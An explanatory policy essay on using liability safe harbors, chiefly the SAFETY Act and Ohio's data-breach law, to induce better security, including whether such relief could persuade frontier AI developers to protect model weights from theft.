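# Liability protections as inducements to join voluntary security programs

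## What is exchanged when legal relief is offered for better security

A voluntary security program sets a security standard, but companies can legally decline to join. Security costs money and rarely brings in revenue, so governments sometimes offer companies something in return for joining. One option that requires no public spending is a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or a fine, if the company meets stated conditions. The main American example is the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technologies. Several states have since made similar offers to companies that hold personal data. A newer question is whether a safe harbor could persuade frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to join such a program.

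These developers most need to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of that report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, both companies are at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale for protecting weights devised by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Level 3 keeps out criminal groups, but only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop government hackers. Anthropic disputes the assessments, which it says RAND made without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, the company said that nation-state attackers with novel methods are outside the scope of its current safeguards,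 and that no frontier developer meets that bar.

A developer could spend more to reach Security Level 5, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, define as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national program to reach that level, with work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities. The developer would bear much of the cost, while most of the harm from a theft could fall on other people. A thief could run the model without some of the developer's safety mechanisms and without any supervision by the developer, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explains. Developers already have reason to protect an asset that cost them billions, and this has led some to hire from US intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence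 to fight state espionage*). But that reason only justifies spending up to what the weights are worth to the developer. Beyond that, a company that considers only its own finances will take other people's losses into account only to the extent that a court would make it pay for them.

### When a company has to pay

A court's power to make a company pay comes from tort law, under which an injured person can sue for compensation. The most general tort is negligence, which *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes as a duty on everyone to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. Judges and juries decide what care was reasonable partly by looking at industry practice. Falling short of its industry's safety standards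 counts heavily against a company, while meeting the applicable rules counts in its favor but does not settle the case.

A security standard can have legal force even before a legislature attaches a safe harbor to it. A company that meets the standard can cite that to a jury in its defense, while one that ignores a widely adopted standard may have to justify its decision. The safe harbor is therefore worth only the protection it adds to what compliance already provides.

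Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. This lowers the value of a safe harbor to a careful developer, because due care is already a defense to negligence. A safe harbor would be worth more under strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took all due care. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and they rarely add to the list.

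To win a negligence claim, a victim must prove both that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. Someone who loses money in a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker used the stolen model and that reasonable security would have prevented the theft of its weights. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, the developer could reply that reasonable security would not have stopped it. Ramakrishnan points out that courts sometimes relax the burden of proving causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

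A company that loses in court pays compensatory damages to cover the victim's losses. If its conduct was egregious, for instance because it knew of a grave risk and ignored it, the court may add punitive damages. These are hard to get. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an essay in favor of stricter liability for AI developers, names the tight limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main failings of current law.

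A company deciding how much to spend on security can summarize its legal risk as its expected liability, which is the damages it would owe multiplied by the chance that it has to pay them. If a theft of model weights would lead to damages of $10 billion, and the company estimates a 1 percent chance of having to pay, its expected liability is $100 million. Legal relief lowers expected liability, and the government can offer that reduction in exchange for better security.

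### The four parts of the exchange

An offer of legal relief for better security must specify what standard the company has to meet, who checks that it does, what relief it gets, and what event triggers that relief. An Ohio law on data breaches, the Revised Code chapter titled *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, specifies all four.

To qualify for legal relief, a company needs a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. How extensive the program must be depends on the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. When a final revision of the framework is published, the company has a year to conform to it.

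Ohio chose the cheapest way to check compliance. Nobody has to inspect a company in advance, but after a breach the company must prove in court that it met the standard. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth warned in *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* that this may be hard, because many of the frameworks are written in general terms and tend to lack a formal certification process. A company therefore pays for security now and may learn only years later whether it qualifies for legal protection. Alternatively, a government office or a third-party assessor (an outside body that checks whether a company meets a standard) could decide beforehand. That costs more to run but gives the company more certainty about what it will get for its spending.

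The relief is an affirmative defense, which defeats or reduces a claim if the company raises and proves it in court. In Ohio it applies to tort claims alleging that a lack of reasonable security caused a data breach. It does not affect claims for breach of contract or for violations of other statutes.

The triggering event is a data breach, and Ohio counts only breaches that expose information about individuals and create a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. Model weights are not ordinarily that kind of information, so an AI developer could run an exemplary security program and still have no defense under the Ohio law when sued by someone harmed with its stolen model.

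When a legislature grants legal relief, future victims lose some or all of their right to compensation, though they never agreed to the exchange. If the security standard is weak or the compliance check is lax, they may not get better security in return. Relief can even weaken security through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss.

### Forms of relief, from weakest to strongest

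Legislatures have used at least six forms of relief. The table puts them in rough order of strength.

| Form of relief | What changes for the company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower regulatory penalty | A regulator may reduce a fine; private lawsuits continue | Under a 2021 amendment, federal health regulators must consider a company's recognized security practices when they set fines for violations of data security rules |
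| No punitive damages | Victims can recover their losses and nothing on top | Connecticut, since 2021, for companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity framework |
| No class actions | Victims cannot pool their claims in one suit | Tennessee, since 2024, for cybersecurity incidents that do not involve gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Affirmative defense | The company escapes or reduces a claim if it proves that it met the conditions | Ohio's law on data breaches |
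| Liability cap | Damages cannot exceed a fixed maximum | The SAFETY Act, which limits the seller's liability to a required amount of insurance |
| Immunity | The claim stops altogether, whatever the company did within the rule's terms | Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), under which people generally cannot sue an online platform over what its users post |

The order is only rough because the value of each form depends on the harm. The company with a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion in damages has an expected liability of $100 million. A $1 billion cap reduces that to $10 million, while an affirmative defense that the company expects to prove half the time reduces it to $50 million. Caps are therefore most valuable to companies that fear a catastrophe. If the damages would be $500 million, the cap has no effect, but the defense still halves the expected liability.

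A ban on class actions, by contrast, protects a company best when many people have each lost a little, as in a typical leak of personal data, because few of them would sue alone. It would do much less for a developer whose stolen model had killed people, because each family's claim would be large enough to justify its own lawsuit.

Two of the examples in the table, Tennessee's ban on class actions and Section 230, are not exchanges, because they give companies relief without requiring them to meet any security standard. Legislatures granted that sort of relief for a different reason.

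### Deterrence and payment

Supporters of Section 230 wanted the internet to grow, and they feared that lawsuits would stifle it. This is the deterrence argument, which holds that fear of liability keeps companies from doing something useful. The argument has a sound economic basis, because an AI developer captures only part of the benefit that its models bring to society. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it might hold back models that do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan raises this as a main objection to strict liability for developers. Fear of liability can also deter safety work. Both Ramakrishnan and van der Merwe and colleagues worry that developers will avoid investigating and documenting the risks of their models, since a plaintiff's lawyer could later use the record against them.

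One argument for legal relief is that it can induce companies to provide security they otherwise would not. *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, by the law firm Blank Rome, describes the state's law as the first in the country to offer companies such relief as a reward for adopting cybersecurity controls.

Advocates of safe harbors can easily move from arguing that liability deters valuable projects to arguing that relief from it will pay for better security, since both arguments begin with a company that fears lawsuits. But the first can be true when the second is false. Suppose a developer expects to earn $80 million from a project that would bring the public benefits worth several billion, but also expects $100 million in liability. The developer drops the project. If the government waives the liability, the project goes ahead. If the government waives it only for developers that meet a security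 standard, and compliance costs $300 million, the developer drops the project again, because the relief is worth at most $100 million to it, which is enough to rescue the project but not to pay for the security.

The two arguments also imply different recipients. If lawsuits deter a useful activity, relief should go to everyone engaged in it, including companies that refuse to adopt the standard. If relief is offered in exchange for better security, it has to be withheld from those companies. A legislature that grants broad immunity because of the deterrence argument has no relief left to offer in exchange for security. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that a shield as broad and unconditional as Section 230 would be a mistake for frontier AI. They are more open to a shield that depends on meeting a standard, but they expect it to weaken the incentive to do more than the standard requires.

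So the argument for offering legal relief in exchange for better security needs evidence that the relief is worth more to the company than the cost of complying, and that the standard demands more than the company would have done anyway. Legislatures can also require better security without offering relief. Blank Rome notes that New York requires certain organizations to meet cybersecurity standards without giving them an express safe harbor for doing so. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom Faisal cites, thinks AI developers could do much more on security and should be required to. A legislature that can pass such a requirement can leave victims' rights as they are, so offering relief makes most sense where the legislature cannot or will not pass one.

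### Why frontier AI developers are candidates

A developer can sometimes limit its liability to customers by contract. It cannot do this with strangers, who have agreed to nothing and are the people stolen weights are most likely to hurt. A legislature, however, can protect the developer from their claims.

The claims are plausible. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose poor security lets an insider steal a model and use it to kill many people. Products liability, the specialized law on defective products, would not apply because the developer never sold or distributed the model, but negligence law would. Courts sometimes excuse a defendant when a criminal did the harm, but they are often less willing to do so if the criminal stole something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was severe and highly foreseeable. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court ruled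 that those who possess anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

It is unclear whether judges would treat model weights like anthrax, and courts in different states may disagree, as they have about gun manufacturers whose products criminals misuse. Anthropic's statement about nation-state attackers could help either side. A company that named the threat in its own risk report would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. But if no frontier developer can yet keep such attackers out, a jury that looks to industry practice may well decide that reasonable care does not require stopping them. A developer's expected liability for failing to stop a foreign intelligence service would then be low, so relief from it would be worth little.

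## How the SAFETY Act limits liability

The Department of Homeland Security reviews each technology before granting SAFETY Act protection, so a company learns whether it qualifies before anyone sues it, not afterward as under Ohio's data breach law. The Act also provides stronger relief than Ohio's law, capping damages for every approved seller and giving some a good chance of having the whole case dismissed.

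Congress passed the Act in November 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks. *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), the statute as printed in the United States Code, has only four sections. Most of the procedure is in the Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006), now Part 25 of title 6 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

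The department justified the Act with the deterrence argument. Insurers were reassessing terrorism risk after September 11, and the department believed companies were holding back useful technologies because they could not insure themselves against a catastrophic lawsuit. The Act therefore protects companies for selling security to others, and in most cases the protection does not depend on how well they guard their own secrets.

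### Applying for approval

A company can seek SAFETY Act approval for any product, service or information technology specifically intended to prevent, detect or deter terrorism, or to limit the harm it causes. Under the regulations, software development, threat assessments and vulnerability studies can also qualify, as can technical standards. The Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* lists a security company's unarmed guard service, approved in February 2026. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* notes that an airport can seek approval for the way it oversees its own security. The organization that runs the site is then the "seller".

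The company can consult the department informally before it applies. Its application must describe the technology, provide evidence that it works, and give details of the company's liability insurance, including policy limits, exclusions and price. The company certifies that the facts are accurate and complete to the best of its knowledge. Estimates, such as how many casualties an attack might cause, need only be made in good faith. The department treats the whole application as confidential, including the fact that the company applied.

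The department tells the company within 30 days whether the application is complete. It then has 90 days to approve it, deny it or ask for more information, and it can take another 45 days without giving a reason. Reviewers may meet the company, commission studies, consult outside experts and rely on tests by an independent laboratory. They also examine the insurance market for the technology.

A rejected applicant has no right of appeal. When commenters asked for one, the Department of Homeland Security replied that a company can still sell its product without SAFETY Act approval.

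### The criteria

The statute lists seven criteria for the department to consider:

- whether the US government has already used the technology, or it has otherwise shown substantial utility and effectiveness
- whether it is available for immediate deployment
- whether the seller faces an extraordinarily large or unquantifiable risk of claims from third parties
- whether there is a substantial likelihood that nobody will deploy the technology without the Act's protection
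- how much risk the public would face without it
- what feasible scientific studies show about its capacity to reduce harm
- whether it would be effective in defending against terrorism

The regulations add two more factors: whether federal, state or local officials have judged the technology suitable for the purpose, and anything else the department considers relevant.

The fourth criterion directly tests the deterrence argument. If the department had to apply it strictly, only technologies that fear of lawsuits was keeping off the market would get relief. But the department can weigh the criteria as it likes, reject an application that fails one, or approve an application that fails several. A company that would have sold its product anyway can therefore still obtain the cap, in which case the public gains nothing from the relief.

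Because of this discretion, the Act also has no single security standard like those Ohio borrowed from existing frameworks. The department may adopt technical standards and count compliance with them in a company's favor. It may also accept evidence that a technology is substantially equivalent to one it has already approved. But an applicant with a new kind of technology cannot look up in advance what the department will accept.

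In its economic analysis, the department acknowledged that companies with less fear of liability might bring forward more technologies that are less effective on average than those already on the market. It tentatively concluded that the public would still gain, but it did not quantify the benefits.

### Three kinds of approval

A developmental testing and evaluation designation is for a technology that is not ready for general sale, such as a prototype that has passed its laboratory tests and needs a field trial. It normally lasts no more than 36 months, and the department can end it at any time. It protects the seller only against claims from attacks that happen while the designation is in effect.

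Designation, the ordinary form of approval, caps the seller's liability. The regulations allow a term of five to eight years, and the Department of Homeland Security's *Benefits To Your Company* gives five years as typical. The seller can apply for renewal during the last two years of the term.

Certification adds a presumption that the government contractor defense applies, which can defeat a claim entirely. Before certifying a technology, the Department of Homeland Security must review its design and conclude that it will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. The seller must conduct safety and hazard analyses and give them to the department. A seller can apply for designation and certification together, but the department will not certify a technology that it has not designated. Certification ends when the designation does.

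When a designation expires, the seller keeps its protection for everything it sold during the term. If it sells a scanner in 2027 under a designation that expires in 2031, the cap still applies to claims over that scanner after an attack in 2040. A scanner it sells in 2032 has no protection unless the seller has renewed the designation. The department can backdate protection to cover sales made before the approval.

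The department can issue a block designation or block certification, open to any qualified seller, for technologies with established performance standards or defined technical characteristics. The department evaluates the technology once and publishes the result. Each seller then files a shorter application, without proving the technical merits again, and normally gets an answer within 60 days. This is the part of the Act closest to a voluntary security program with a common standard, because companies can see the requirements before they decide whether to join. Government agencies can also ask the department to assess a technology they plan to buy, so that the winning bidder gets a faster review.

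### Changes after approval

Under an early version of the regulations, a seller automatically lost its protection if it made a "significant modification" to an approved technology without the department's approval. Companies and the American Bar Association objected that, after an attack, a victim's lawyer could search through years of minor changes to find one that had voided the protection.

The department softened its position on modifications in the final regulations. A seller must report a change that takes the technology outside the description in its approval, and the change counts as approved if the department does not respond within 60 days. If the department objects and the seller does not fix the problem, the department can announce that the approval does not apply to the modified technology. A modification never ends protection automatically or retroactively, and changes that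 a customer makes without the seller's consent do not affect protection. The department also said that it did not generally intend to attach conditions to its approvals, since a victim could later argue that the seller had broken one.

These rules make the relief dependable, and therefore more valuable to a company, but they also mean that most of the checking happens when a seller applies for approval. A SAFETY Act seller must show that its technology deserved approval, perhaps several years before the attack, whereas a company in Ohio must show that its cybersecurity program met the standard when the breach occurred.

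### What a victim gives up

After designation, a victim can sue only in federal court, although the judge still generally applies the tort law of the state where the attack took place. The victim therefore has to prove the same things as before, such as carelessness and causation.

The SAFETY Act bars punitive damages, however badly the seller behaved. It also bars prejudgment interest, which compensates victims for the years between their injury and the court's decision. At 5 percent simple interest, a victim who waits six years for a $1 million judgment loses $300,000 in interest.

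The Act also limits a seller's liability for noneconomic harm, such as pain, mental anguish and the loss of a family member's companionship, to the seller's share of responsibility. In many kinds of cases, by contrast, courts can apply joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of the people responsible. If a jury assigns 10 percent of the blame to the seller and 90 percent to the attackers, a victim with $1 million of pain and suffering can collect $100,000 from the seller under the Act. The victim would have to seek the other $900,000 from the attackers, who may be dead or have no money. The limit does not apply to economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages.

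Someone who suffered no physical harm cannot recover noneconomic damages, and the regulations exclude mental pain and fear of injury from the definition of physical harm. A survivor who escaped unhurt but developed severe trauma would therefore get none. As the statute is worded, a widow who was not at the scene also could not recover for the loss of her husband's companionship.

Finally, the court must subtract whatever the victim has received, or is entitled to receive, from other sources because of the attack. The department gives insurance and government benefits as examples. If a family had paid for life insurance, the court would deduct the payout from what the seller owes them.

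The SAFETY Act expressly preserves every claim against people who commit terrorism, knowingly take part in it or conspire to do so.

### How the department sets the cap

The most important protection is the cap, which equals the amount of liability insurance the department requires the seller to carry. The cap covers all claims against the seller from one attack, including claims by other defendants for a contribution to the damages they owe. A seller that maintains its insurance should therefore never have to pay damages itself, as long as the insurer pays as it should.

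The department decides how much insurance to require for each technology separately. Its reviewers consider how much insurance the seller and sellers of comparable technologies already carry, how much is available on the world market, how the technology will be used, and past losses from mass-casualty attacks. The statute bars the department from requiring more insurance than is reasonably available from private insurers, or so much that the cost would unreasonably distort the technology's price.

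Both limits depend on what the seller can afford and what insurers will sell, so the cap can be far below the harm an attack would cause. A technology that protects a crowded stadium might prevent billions of dollars in losses, but if its seller can reasonably buy only $50 million of coverage, the cap is $50 million. The Act does not create a fund to pay victims the difference.

Under a 1958 law, federal agencies can indemnify certain contractors against uninsurable risks, which means promising to cover their losses. Taxpayers then bear the cost, and victims can still receive full compensation. The Department of Homeland Security expected the SAFETY Act to make such promises unnecessary in many cases. That would shift the cost of a large attack from taxpayers to victims.

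A seller can ask the department to change the required amount of insurance if circumstances change. If the seller lets its insurance lapse, the cap stays the same, and the seller owes damages up to that amount from its own assets. The department can terminate the designation of a seller that fails to confirm that it has the required insurance, but only later sales would lose protection.

### Why victims cannot sue the seller's customers

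If the cap protected only the seller, victims would sue other companies instead. After an attack on a stadium, for example, they could sue the owner for relying on a faulty scanner, or the supplier that made the scanner's sensor. Those companies could then sue the seller to recover their losses.

The department says a claim over how an approved technology performed can be brought only against its seller. Its regulations bar such claims against buyers, their contractors, later users and the seller's suppliers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, likewise lists protection for others "in the supply and distribution chain" among the Act's purposes. This can give customers a reason to choose an approved technology, since they get protection without applying for it.

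The statute supports this reading less clearly than the regulations suggest. It provides for a federal claim "only for claims for injuries that are proximately caused by sellers," which the department takes to mean that only sellers can be sued. But another section requires the seller's insurance to protect suppliers and customers "to the extent of their potential liability," which implies that they can be sued too. When several companies pointed out this mismatch in their comments, the department kept its reading and stopped requiring sellers to insure suppliers and customers. A court that read the insurance provision literally could still let victims sue customers.

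The Act also requires the seller and the companies it deals with to waive claims against one another, so that each bears its own losses from an attack. Since a seller cannot force its business partners to sign, the regulations accept a diligent, good-faith effort to obtain the waivers.

### The government contractor defense

Designation limits what victims can collect, while certification may leave them with nothing. Certification does this through a defense that judges created for military suppliers, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988).

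In 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure. A jury awarded $725,000.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that federal law can shield a manufacturer from such a claim by preempting, or displacing, state law. The majority reasoned that if Virginia could punish a company for building what the government had ordered, the company would either refuse the work or raise its price, and either would hurt the government. People generally cannot sue the federal government over its policy judgments, and designing military equipment often involves such judgments, such as how to balance safety against combat performance. A lawsuit against the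 manufacturer would indirectly challenge the same judgment.

The Court required that the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment conformed to them, and that the supplier had warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The Court did not want to protect every sale to the government. If an official orders a standard helicopter by its model number, the government has made no real decision about its hatch, so there is no special reason to shield the manufacturer from liability for it.

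Certification under the SAFETY Act keeps the name of this defense but relaxes its conditions.

| | Ordinary defense under *Boyle* | Defense with SAFETY Act certification |
|---|---|---|
| Whose specifications | Ones that the government approved with reasonable precision | The seller's own |
| Who the customer is | The federal government | Any customer, public or private |
| Who must prove what | The contractor must prove all three conditions | The court presumes that the defense applies |
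| What defeats it | Failure to prove any of the conditions | Proof that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it gave information to the department |

The Court's reasons for the defense do not apply to many of these sales. When a private stadium buys a scanner that the seller designed, the government has not chosen the design and will not pay a higher price if the seller loses in court. The protection has to be justified by the need to encourage such technologies and by the department's review of their safety.

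Victims will find the presumption hard to overcome. The regulations require clear and convincing evidence that the seller knowingly and deliberately set out to deceive the department, a stricter standard than the usual one in civil cases. A seller that hid a failed test from reviewers could lose the presumption, but one that carelessly never ran the test would keep it unless the department had noticed the gap and refused certification.

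*OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts, calls this protection "presumptive immunity from suit." But the statute does not list which kinds of claims the defense defeats. The Department of Homeland Security considers it clear that certification protects against claims of defective design and failure to warn. It is less clear whether certification would protect a guard company with sound procedures if its guards ignored them on the day of the attack.

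The recent Supreme Court decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* shows why that case is difficult. A soldier sued a military contractor over a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan, alleging that the contractor had negligently supervised the employee who carried it out. In April 2026 the Court ruled six to three that *Boyle* does not protect a contractor that failed to follow the government's instructions (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone...*, 2026). Victims of the careless guards could argue that the same principle limits the SAFETY Act defense. The guard company could reply that only fraud or willful misconduct in its application defeats the statute's presumption. It could also cite the department's view that Congress adopted the defense as it stood in 2002, so later rulings do not change it.

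### What counts as an act of terrorism

The Act's protections apply only to claims connected with an event that the Secretary of Homeland Security determines is an "act of terrorism." The act must be unlawful and must cause harm "to a person, property, or entity, in the United States," although harm to US airlines and certain ships can occur abroad. It must also involve the use or attempted use of a weapon or other means "designed or intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss" to US citizens or institutions.

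This definition is broader than the everyday meaning of terrorism. It does not require a political motive or a foreign group, and the regulations count financial harm. The department also reads the statute to cover attacks launched from abroad whose effects reach the United States, and it specifically mentions cyberterrorism, where the attacker's location may be hard to establish.

An attack that fits the definition does not trigger the Act until the Secretary determines that it does. This is the only power under the Act that the regulations do not let the Secretary delegate to the official who runs the program. The statute sets no deadline for the determination, so a seller whose technology was approved years earlier may still not know right after an attack whether its liability is capped.

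### A $2 billion attack

Suppose a company sells scanners to a stadium, and a design flaw lets attackers carry explosives past them. The attack causes $2 billion of economic losses. A court finds that the company was negligent and is liable under state law for the full amount. The company has $100 million of liability insurance, the same amount the department would require if the company had approval. The Secretary has determined that the attack was an act of terrorism.

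The amount victims can recover from the company depends on its SAFETY Act approval and its wealth. The table compares a company rich enough to pay any judgment with one that has $300 million in assets besides its insurance.

| Approval | Recovered from a rich seller | Recovered from a seller with $300 million of assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $400 million |
| Designation | $100 million | $100 million |
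| Certification | Nothing | Nothing |

Designation bars victims from seeking punitive damages and interest and, on the department's reading, from suing the stadium over the scanners. Designation costs the rich seller's victims $1.9 billion but the smaller seller's victims $300 million, because the smaller seller could never have paid the full damages.

With designation, victims recover 5 cents for every dollar they lost. If they divide the money in proportion to their losses, a family that lost $2 million gets $100,000. Suppose the family also received $500,000 from life insurance. The Act does not specify whether the court subtracts this before or after applying the cap. If the court subtracts it before, the family still has a claim of $1.5 million and gets a share of the money. If the court subtracts it afterward, the deduction is larger than the family's share, and the family gets nothing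 from the seller.

With certification, victims recover nothing unless they can prove that the seller deceived the department. Even then, they would probably not recover the full $2 billion. Fraud defeats the presumption that the contractor defense applies, but the statute has no fraud exception to the cap, so as written, a seller that lied to get certified would still owe no more than $100 million.

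Designation gives the seller most of the benefit. If the rich seller estimates a 1 percent chance of such a judgment, its expected liability is $20 million without approval and $1 million with designation, which its insurer covers. Certification removes the remaining $1 million, but that saving goes first to the insurer and reaches the seller only through lower premiums. Certification may also spare the seller a long trial.

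These figures assume that the Secretary is certain to make the determination. If the seller expects only a 50 percent chance of that, its expected liability with designation is $10.5 million, and the relief is worth half as much.

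## What the SAFETY Act has achieved since 2002

Companies apply steadily for SAFETY Act approval, although no court appears to have enforced the Act's liability cap or its other main protections. The Department of Homeland Security had approved more than 1,400 applications by May 2025, according to *Luncheon With Special Guests From DHS* (Jones, Parker and colleagues, 2025), the slides from an industry event where the program's deputy director spoke. There is much less evidence on whether those approvals made anyone safer.

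### Applications and approvals

The program began slowly. The first applications arrived at the start of fiscal year 2004, and by August 2006 the department had approved a little over 70 products, as Government Executive (2006) reported. Some applicants had waited more than a year for an answer. New managers cleared the backlog after the final regulations came out in mid-2006, according to the White House budget office's assessment of the program, *Detailed Information on the Science and Technology* (2008).

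| | Fiscal year 2006 | Fiscal year 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 104 | 170 |
| Designations and certifications awarded | 66 | 84 |
| Average processing time | 163 days | 113 days |
| Average cost to process an application | $49,057 | $29,493 |

The program's managers wanted applications to grow by about 10 percent a year, to 203 in 2013. Later figures suggest that this growth did not last. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act* estimated that companies would submit 170 new applications a year, the same number as in 2007. Of these, 130 would be for designation, 20 for developmental testing, 10 for certification and 10 under block designations. The department also expected 60 renewals a year. It based these estimates on past submissions, though its categories may not match those used in 2007.

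SAFETY Act approvals have been steady. HSToday reported the thousandth about 15 years after the first, and the Department of Homeland Security added roughly 400 in the next six years, an average of a little under 70 a year in both periods. The total may count a company again each time it renews.

Most applicants seek only designation. This fits the stadium example, in which designation removed nearly all of the seller's expected liability. The extra safety review for certification may also deter companies. The Department of Homeland Security's *Certifications* lists ten approvals between mid-December 2024 and late June 2025, some of which may be renewals.

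Reviewers now plan to spend 50 of the 120 days that the regulations normally allow on the technical and economic reviews, and 40 on consolidating the results and reaching a decision. Time spent waiting for a company to answer questions counts toward the 120 days.

### From scanners to whole stadiums

Most of the early approvals went to equipment makers. Of the about 70 products that Government Executive counted in 2006, 14 were air sensors for biological and chemical agents, 14 were intruder detectors, and 12 were technologies and services for weapons screening at airports. Only three approvals were for security personnel.

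The National Football League helped open the program to site owners. It began working with the department in 2008, first on best practices for stadium security, American Security Today reported. The two then drew up a matrix that lets stadium operators match their own measures to those practices when they apply to the program. An early list of approved venues included eight football stadiums, three baseball parks and Madison Square Garden.

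The Department of Homeland Security approved the security programs of two more venues, Petco Park in San Diego and Allegiant Stadium in Las Vegas, on May 1, 2026. The Petco Park program draws on Major League Baseball's best practices. Later that month the department approved the program at Mercedes-Benz Stadium in Atlanta, a venue for the 2026 World Cup.

Stadium approvals resemble a voluntary security program more closely than scanner approvals do. A league writes a security standard, a stadium compares itself with it, and the government decides whether the stadium's security qualifies for liability protection. The owner also gets that protection for securing its own site rather than for selling security to others, as a scanner maker does.

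Owners of other kinds of property have won similar approvals. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security approved the company-wide security program of American Water, a utility, including its risk management, staff training and corporate oversight. In September 2026 the department approved the security plan of Cincinnati's airport. HSToday also mentions approvals for shopping malls and the headquarters of Bloomberg, the financial information company. An AI developer seeking approval for how it guards its model weights would be following these precedents.

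The trucking and logistics company Ryder won certification for a supply chain security program that complies with the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, another voluntary federal program. Ryder could therefore cite its compliance with one agency's standard when applying to another agency for legal relief.

Cybersecurity companies also joined. In 2015 FireEye announced that the department had certified its malware detection engine and the cloud service that supplied the engine with threat data. The same year, a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on whether the SAFETY Act office could encourage good cybersecurity practice within its existing framework. Jones and colleagues list cybersecurity among the fields the program has reached and artificial intelligence among those still to come.

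The program still mainly covers physical security. None of the 20 approvals on the department's lists for February to May and September to October 2026 was for a primarily cybersecurity product. They included explosive-detection dogs, vehicle barriers, baggage scanners and a system for tracking drones.

### The Las Vegas lawsuits

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on the crowd at a country music festival, killing 60 people. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the concert venue. Survivors and bereaved families blamed the company, in part for failing to notice that the gunman had filled his suite with guns.

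MGM responded by suing them on July 13, 2018, asking federal courts for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on the parties' legal rights that awards no damages (Pashkoff, 2018, *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*). It named more than 800 defendants in California and more than 200 in Nevada (MPR News, 2018, *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting*). All of them had threatened to sue MGM or had brought suits that were later dismissed. The Conversation estimated that a victory would have disposed of about 2,500 potential claims at once.

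MGM relied on the SAFETY Act approval of Contemporary Services Corporation, the festival's security contractor. MGM's own security had no such approval. MGM based its argument on the department's view that victims can sue only the seller of an approved technology, and only in federal court. The contractor was the seller and MGM was its customer, so MGM argued that the victims had no claim against it if the shooting counted as an act of terrorism.

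If the courts had agreed, the victims could have sought compensation only from the contractor, up to its liability cap. They might not have received even that if the contractor was certified, because certification would have also let it raise the government contractor defense. The ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting* describes the contractor as certified, but the Los Angeles Times's *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors, claiming a Sept. 11-era terrorism law* (2018) mentions only a designation.

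One weakness in MGM's argument was that the contractor had guarded the concert, while many of the victims' complaints concerned the hotel. Brian Finch, a Washington lawyer whom the ABA Journal interviewed, called the case the first test of the SAFETY Act and said MGM was drawing "far too broad of a circle." A second weakness was that, on MGM's reading, a company could escape liability for its own carelessness in one building by hiring approved guards for another, without improving the security that had failed.

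Second, the Secretary of Homeland Security had not determined that the shooting was an act of terrorism. Fortune (2018) reported that the FBI had not called it terrorism either, because the gunman had no clear motive. The Secretary did not need a motive to make the determination, since the Act's definition does not require one. But MGM was asking judges to apply the Act without that determination.

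The public reacted harshly. In CBS News' *Las Vegas shooting survivor*, one survivor said the lawsuit "feels like bullets flying at my head." An MGM spokeswoman suggested that the federal suits would ultimately help the victims. According to The Conversation, MGM thought a large reduction in its liability was worth the damage to its brand.

The parties settled before any judge ruled on the argument. In October 2019 MGM agreed, without admitting liability, to pay between $735 million and $800 million, depending on how many victims took part. A Nevada judge approved an $800 million settlement for about 4,400 claimants in September 2020. MGM's insurers paid $751 million of it.

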